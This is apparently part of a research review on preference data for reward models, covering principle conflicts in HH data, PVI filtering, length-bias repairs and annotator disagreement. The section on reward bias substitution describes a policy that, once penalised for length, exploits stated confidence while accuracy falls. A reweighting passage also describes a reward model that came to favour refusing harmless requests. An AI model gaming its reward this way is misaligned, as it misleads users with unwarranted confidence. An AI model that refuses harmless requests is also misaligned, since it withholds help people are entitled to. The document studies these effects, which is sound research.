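Two people may agree that a reply should be helpful and cautious but choose differently when they can't have both. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, looked for such conflicts in HH's harmlessness data and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. They had GPT-4o compare the responses in each pair on 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and allowed it to express no preference.

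The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, and none matched the human label in all of its conflicts. In the other pairs, the principles either all favoured the same response or gave no guidance. Buyl and colleagues summarised the conflicts by giving each principle c a weight w and modelling the probability that the human label agrees with c over a conflicting principle d as σ(w_c − w_d), the same formula that reward models use for responses. In HH, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty had the highest weights. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech had the lowest, as expected when workers were judging harm.

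When the principles agreed, the human label contradicted them in 28.9% of HH pairs and 14.4% of PKU pairs. The researchers call this arbitrary, but *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that misreading or ignoring the principles is a better description.

Neither description is established. A pair counts as a consensus if GPT-4o detects a difference on one principle and none on the other 20, so a single doubtful judgement can decide whether a pair qualifies. The annotators never saw this list, and they may have cared about something that isn't on it. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers more often than GPT-4o did here, so the 28.9% is not remarkable. The study's "human annotator" is also a crowd, and its weights may describe a compromise that no individual holds.

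Reward models trained on the HH labels learned a similar ordering of principles, reversing 14% to 21% of the pairs. The language models trained with those reward models reversed 44% and 71%, barely changed from 39% and 69% before training, which the researchers interpret as a failure to pass on human priorities. The 69% and 71% figures come from a Llama model that, before this training, contradicted the principles' consensus in 66% of HH pairs. That is more often than chance, so the question put to the model may not have measured its preferences properly.

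### Does disagreement leave more that nobody can name?

Searches for heuristics depend on features that someone can describe or a program can check. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's judgement such features miss. They collected 42 prediction tasks from seven fields, including predicting which short stories win upvotes and which papers a conference accepts. For each task, they compared a model given only scores on named criteria with a full model also given the text.

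On Reddit stories, the AUC was 0.665 for the named criteria and 0.792 for the full model. Chance is 0.5, so the criteria account for 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%, of the full model's improvement over chance. The rest is the *articulability gap*. The researchers first tried to remove irrelevant features from the data, but any heuristic they missed would add to the gap, as real taste does.

The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This does not show that the gap grows with disagreement, because thousands of voters can disagree less than two reviewers do. Spangher and colleagues used how hard the outcome was to predict as a rough substitute for disagreement, and found almost no relationship with the relative size of the gap (0.09). Low predictability is a poor measure of disagreement, because people may agree for reasons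 that aren't in the text.

Even the link with the number of people is tentative. The researchers screened about forty properties of the fields, and a p-value of 0.016 is weak evidence after that many comparisons. Also, in tasks based on votes, the number of voters is part of the outcome.

Most of the tasks record only a final result, such as a vote total, so disagreement can't be measured directly. Peer review is the main exception. For 32,765 conference papers, the researchers randomly split each paper's reviewers into two groups, and the groups' average recommendations had a correlation of 0.54. With such data, one could compare the gap for papers whose reviewers agreed with the gap for those whose reviewers didn't.

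### The experiment that would test the detectors

None of these studies tested data maps or PVI on preference pairs with several recorded labels, and it is unclear whether anyone has. *Diverging Preferences* tested the final margin, which is related to PVI, but not how predictions change during training. For memorisation, the closest test is by Verhoeven and colleagues, who compared their scores with estimates of disagreement between Community Alignment users.

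A direct test could use the Community Alignment prompts for which at least ten people judged the same responses. A pair on which people split 60 to 40 looks unanimous 16% of the time with four labels, but less than 1% of the time with ten.

1. For each pair, pick one person's choice at random as the recorded label and hide the others.
2. Train reward models on these pairs and draw a data map. Train others with the pairs held out and calculate PVI. Repeat both with several random seeds.
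3. After a month or more, show the original annotators each pair again with everyone's reasons, and ask which response they would choose now.
4. Measure how well each score separates labels that people withdraw from minority choices that they stand by.
5. Compare the results with simpler detectors, such as the difference in length or one extra person's label.

The fourth step should compare only pairs with similar splits, because PVI tends to be lower for smaller minorities whether or not their choices are mistakes. Otherwise, a score that detects only unpopular choices could appear to detect mistakes.

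The experiment could be small. VariErr's annotators rejected about 11% of their own explanations. At that rate, 1,000 labels would include about 110 withdrawn ones, and the AUC for distinguishing these from 300 minority choices that annotators stood by would have a standard error of about 0.03.

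## What happens when flagged pairs are removed, balanced or reweighted

If unbalanced labels taught a reward model to favour long responses, retraining it on balanced labels should remove that preference, and the model should still recognise good responses. Retraining on changed data therefore tests the diagnosis that prompted the change. Results so far are mixed. Most studies measure success by agreement with recorded labels or by win rates, neither of which shows what happens to minority opinions.

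### Three early attempts to remove the length heuristic

Singhal and colleagues changed the training data of their Llama-7B reward models in three ways:

- *Balancing.* They discarded pairs until length no longer predicted the labels.
- *Truncation.* They kept about half the pairs, chosen by mean margin, to find out whether a few easy pairs had dominated training.
- *Random pairing.* They added 25% more pairs of the artificial kind described earlier, in which a good answer to another prompt counts as rejected.

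Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy, then the correlation of its rewards with length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| With random pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but it also removed almost everything else the model had learned. Its accuracy was 52.6%, which is only two standard errors above guessing on about 1,600 test pairs. Some loss was inevitable because the longer response still won more often in the test data, and the model could no longer use length to predict the winner. Balancing also shrinks the training set, by at least 11% for WebGPT and 26% for RLCD.

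The results on Stack Exchange support the diagnosis best. A policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for the starting model, and simulated judges preferred it to the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. The reward model evidently learned a better signal once length no longer predicted the labels. On RLCD, where the correlation with length remained after balancing, the new policy won only 44% of the time.

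Truncation lowered accuracy on all three datasets, but this is weak evidence about easy pairs because halving a dataset can lower accuracy by itself, and the researchers did not compare the result with training on a random half. It is also unclear which pairs they kept. They describe the kept pairs as low-confidence, but the printed rule requires a mean margin below one threshold and above a larger one, which is impossible. If "and" should be "or", they kept the pairs with the lowest and highest mean margins and discarded the rest.

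Random pairing was the only change that lowered the correlation everywhere without reducing accuracy. Singhal and colleagues say it doesn't target length, but it may do so by accident. The good answers it labels as rejected tend to be the longer ones, so the added pairs probably favour short responses. If the added pairs favoured short responses as often as the original WebGPT pairs favour long ones, the longer response's overall win rate would fall from 55.7% to 53.4%.

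A lower correlation did not guarantee shorter output. With random pairs, the correlation on RLCD fell from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy's responses were longer, at 112 tokens compared with 94 under ordinary PPO.

### Filtering by PVI

In *Data Checklist*, Zhang and colleagues dropped all pairs with a PVI below zero and trained Mistral-7B on the rest with DPO. DPO implies a reward for each response, proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training changed its probability. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which this implied reward is higher for the chosen response. Preference accuracy is the share in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability.

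| Training data | Pairs | Reward accuracy | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-harmless, all | 43,000 | 72.74% | 60.42% |
| HH-harmless, negative PVI removed | 35,000 | 73.53% | 64.63% |
| HH-harmless, random subset | 35,000 | 71.40% | 60.72% |
| UltraFeedback, all | 61,000 | 72.35% | 55.05% |
| UltraFeedback, negative PVI removed | 34,000 | 71.00% | 55.50% |

On the harmlessness data, training on the filtered pairs worked better than training on the full dataset or a random subset of the same size, as expected if low-PVI pairs contribute little. On UltraFeedback, reward accuracy fell slightly after filtering, but without a random subset for comparison, the result doesn't show whether selecting pairs by PVI was better than selecting them at random. When Zhang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into five groups by PVI, the lowest group was the least useful and the middle and moderately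 high groups were the most useful.

T5-base had probably trained on the harmlessness pairs it scored and memorised some of their labels. A preference pair has a negative PVI when the model ranks the two responses against the label, so from the harmlessness figures, T5-base must have agreed with about 82% of the labels. Singhal and colleagues' much larger reward model agreed with only 68% on held-out harmlessness pairs. A filter based on T5-base's scores would therefore keep some bad labels, and some minority opinions, that held-out scores would flag.

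For length in SHP, Zhang and colleagues used a simpler rule, removing any pair with one response more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. The trained model's responses shrank from 108.8 words to 56.6, while preference accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. This is good evidence that pairs with large length differences had been making the model wordy. It is less clear that the labels were responsible, because DPO trains directly on the responses and the filter may also have changed the typical length of chosen responses.

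### Easy pairs or hard pairs

Researchers disagree about whether to train on easy or hard pairs, partly because they define difficulty differently.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (ICML 2025) measures a pair's difficulty by its average loss when held out of training. It splits the data in half, trains a model on each half with DPO, scores the other half, and does this three times. For DPO's implied reward, a high loss is the same as a low PVI. Keeping the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%.

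Other studies select pairs by the gap between the two responses' rewards. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assumed access to an "oracle" reward model that gives the true rewards, and called a pair easy if the gap was large. Training on easier pairs consistently produced better reward models and policies, especially with smaller base models. The easiest 20% often did at least as well as the full dataset. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also favour large gaps, as does *Less is More* (2025), which combines the gaps from several reward sources to reduce noise. By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small gaps because they produce larger training updates.

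Three invented pairs show how much the definition matters:

| Margin | Loss | Size of the gap | Strength of the update (1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 2 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 2 | 0.881 |

The pair with a margin of −2 is the hardest if difficulty is measured by loss, but it is as easy as the pair with a margin of 2 if difficulty is measured by the size of the gap. Such pairs never occur if the oracle also supplies the labels, so an oracle study can't show how to handle them. The argument from larger updates has a related weakness. A pair with a margin of −2 produces the largest update, but an easy pair with a wrong label looks exactly the same, so a large update may move the model in the wrong direction.

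#### Scoring prompts instead of pairs

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, score each prompt. They sample several responses, use a reward model to calculate the probability p that each response beats each of the others, and take the variance:

preference variance = average of (p − ½)² over all ordered pairs of responses

With two responses per prompt, this ranks prompts by the size of the reward gap. With more, the ranking also depends on how many pairs have a clear winner. For example, if five responses have rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, four of the ten pairs have a winner and the variance is 0.093. Rewards of 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3 have a smaller gap between top and bottom, but six pairs have a winner and the variance is higher, at 0.123.

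Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt with low variance can produce only small updates in DPO. This is only an upper limit on the updates, so it doesn't show that high-variance prompts are useful. In their experiments, the half of the prompts with the highest variance usually did better than a random half, by up to 3.4 points of length-controlled win rate. They also report a win rate of 37.0% after training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback, compared with 36.4% for the full dataset. That difference is well within sampling error for AlpacaEval's 805 questions, but matching the full dataset with a tenth of the prompts is still useful. The paper describes the UltraFeedback labels as human, but GPT-4 supplied them.

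High variance means that some responses are clearly better than others, so this study is closer to the "easy" side than its emphasis on informative prompts suggests. Most of the evidence therefore favours pairs with a clear difference, although the Alignment Data Map's selection rule favours the opposite. But in many of these experiments a language model or a reward model chose the winners, and clear gaps may be less useful when the labels come from people who disagree.

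#### Why the hard pairs hurt

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* attributes the harm from hard pairs to limited model capacity. For Qwen-2.5 models trained on a small, carefully curated dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% with 3 billion parameters to 81% with 14 billion. Using a 3-billion-parameter model to select pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model helped, but less than using the 7-billion-parameter model itself.

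The paper also tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% brought no improvement, and the paper concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The test can't support that conclusion, because flipping a whole group of labels helps only when more than half of them are wrong. If 40% of the labels in that group were wrong, flipping them all would leave 60% wrong. Flipping also can't help where people are evenly split.

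The paper acknowledges that its method favours longer responses as a limitation. Length also inflates the gains, since Mistral-7B's win rate rose by 16.4 points in the ordinary comparison but by 12.0 in one that corrects for length. The method could be strengthening the length heuristic. Suppose the longer response wins in 60% of pairs and the model scoring them relies only on length. The hardest 40% are then the pairs in which the shorter response won. Removing them leaves only pairs in which the longer response won, and raises the usable information in length from 0.03 bits to 1 bit. A real model doesn't rely only on length, so the effect would be weaker but in the same direction. Comparing how often the longer response wins before and after filtering by loss or PVI would show whether this has happened.

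### When removing one heuristic strengthens another

A policy that can no longer gain reward from length may exploit something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. In their GRPO experiment, they subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right.

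The researchers see this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler possibility is that the penalty removed hedges directly, since they take up tokens and, at a λ of 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points. This could have happened even if the reward model had no preference for confidence. The penalty could also have removed explanations that help a model reach the right answer, since these take up tokens too. Either way, length improved while accuracy got worse, so the penalty would have passed a test that measured only length.

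Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward, not the data, but balancing or filtering the data could have the same effect, since these methods also lower the reward for one feature and leave the others in place. The researchers prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a substitution, even if the true rewards are known, because the outcome depends on the policy's starting point. Even with the same repaired reward model, a policy has little opportunity to exploit a bonus for confidence unless it already varies its expressed confidence.

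Their survey of 30 published repairs found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting. In one of those five, by Bu and colleagues, suppressing length more than doubled the error rate on pairs classed as length-sensitive. People had often preferred the longer response in those pairs, but the repairs penalised it.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method that subtracts the estimated effect of length from the rewards. On AlpacaEval prompts, it lowered the average absolute correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models ended with a negative correlation, which in three of them was stronger than the correlation before the correction. Because policy training compares responses to the same prompt, the correction created an incentive to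 write too little.

### Reweighting by susceptibilities

Instead of removing pairs, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, gave each one a weight. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs, then sampled many slightly different versions of it by adding noise to its parameters during further training. Across these versions, they compared the loss on each training pair with the loss on each part of RM-Bench. The *susceptibility* is

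χ = −covariance(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss).

Suppose three versions of the reward model have losses of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 on a pair, relative to the average, and losses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on RM-Bench's Hard split. Versions that fit the pair better do worse on the Hard split. The covariance is −0.0067, so χ is 0.0067, and giving the pair more weight should raise the Hard loss. The method is closely related to influence functions and, like them, requires a trusted set of examples, which here is the benchmark.

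In RM-Bench's Easy split, the correct response is longer or more elaborately formatted than the incorrect one, and the Hard split reverses this. Wang and colleagues computed weights for the training pairs that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, then retrained the model from its starting point. About 5.3% of pairs received negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the labels.

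The table gives accuracy before and after, averaged over five runs.

| Kind of prompt | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
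| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on all three splits, so the fall on Easy is not in itself a failure. The overall gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, but accuracy on same-style pairs shows that the model became no better at judging content. By category, the gap disappeared for chat, stayed the same for code, and reversed for harmless requests in the safety category, where the model now did much better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

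Wang and colleagues traced much of that last problem to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The weights tended to be lower for pairs whose chosen response was longer, and answers are usually longer than refusals, so the weighting also removed evidence that refusing a harmless request is bad. A finer target, with separate losses for each kind of prompt, reduced the damage and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

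The main result is somewhat circular, because the researchers used RM-Bench as both the target and the test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. But the same weights also worked on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a Llama model. Fixing DynaCF's weights before training did harm. Those weights came from an untrained reward model, whereas the weights here came from a fully trained one, which may explain the difference.

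### What filtering does to minority labels

None of these experiments tested whether the discarded labels were errors or minority opinions. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs on which people split 60 to 40, a calibrated model gives only the minority labels a negative PVI, so dropping pairs with PVI below zero discards about 400 labels and keeps the 600 that agree with the majority. The remaining labels look unanimous, so training on them would push a model's probability for the majority label above 0.6, and a new estimate of usable information would rise from 0.03 bits towards 1 bit.

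Suppose the retrained model gives the majority choice a probability of 0.95. On new, unfiltered labels it is still right 60% of the time, as often as the calibrated model, because both always pick the same response. But its average loss is 1.23, compared with 0.67 for the calibrated model. The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report could therefore stay the same or improve while the model became badly overconfident about contested pairs.

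The loss also affects some groups of annotators more than others. Suppose 60% of annotators belong to a group that picks response A 80% of the time, and the rest belong to one that picks A 30% of the time. A wins 60% of the votes overall. Removing the votes for B discards 20% of the first group's labels and 70% of the second's, so the second group's share of the data falls from 40% to 20%.

Filtering by the size of the gap removes the majority's labels along with the minority's, because a calibrated model gives all these pairs a small margin. This favors neither opinion, but the reward model then has to score contested topics using what it learned from uncontested ones. Swapping labels goes further than either filter, because it changes a preference for B into a preference for A.

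#### Soft labels and ties

If several people have judged a pair, one can train on the share q who chose response A. With m as the margin of A over B, the loss becomes

−q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m),

which is lowest at the same margin as for separate votes, log(q / (1 − q)). At a margin of 2, an ordinary label for A still pushes the margin up. A soft label of 0.6 pushes it down, because the predicted probability of 0.88 is too high.

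Soft labels keep a network from memorising one person's vote as though everyone agreed, and keep a filter from flagging that vote as an error. But each pair needs several votes. If annotators in general split 60 to 40, three of them would still all agree on 28% of pairs, and those pairs would get a soft label of 0 or 1.

Applying the same soft label to every pair doesn't help much. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* tested a version that assumes each label has a 0.6 probability of being correct. Mistral-7B's win rate rose only from 12.5% to 12.7%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 15.5% to 14.8%. This method assigns the same uncertainty to a question about nut allergies as to one about infidelity, even though the first has a more settled answer.

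A tie is a soft label of 0.5. If two responses differ in length and annotators call them equally good, any bonus for length raises the loss on that pair, so ties can teach a reward model to ignore a feature. The label doesn't show whether people disagree, because a pair on which nobody has a preference would get the same 0.5 as one that splits people evenly.

#### Keeping the annotator's identity

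Giving the model the annotator's identity or group preserves information that soft labels average away. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Geva, Goldberg and Berant in which adding annotator identifiers to the input improved predictions on language-understanding datasets.

The table compares the options for the 1,000 pairs. It assumes that 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, and that a model stops at a probability of 0.95 when all the labels it sees agree.

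| Training data | Predicted probability of A | Accuracy on new labels | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single labels | 0.60 | 60% | 0.67 |
| Negative PVI removed | 0.95 | 60% | 1.23 |
| Soft labels | 0.60 | 60% | 0.67 |
| Labels with the annotator's group | 0.95 for one group, 0.05 for the other | 100% | 0.05 |

Giving the model each annotator's group also makes filtering safer. If a member of the second group picks A by accident, a model given only the text assigns that label a positive PVI, because most people chose A. A model also given the group assigns it a PVI of −3.32 and assigns 0.93 to the group's sincere votes for B, so the filter removes the accidental label and keeps the sincere votes. The filter would still remove sincere votes from people who disagree with their own group. Someone must also still decide which group's reward the policy should maximise when the user's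 group is unknown.
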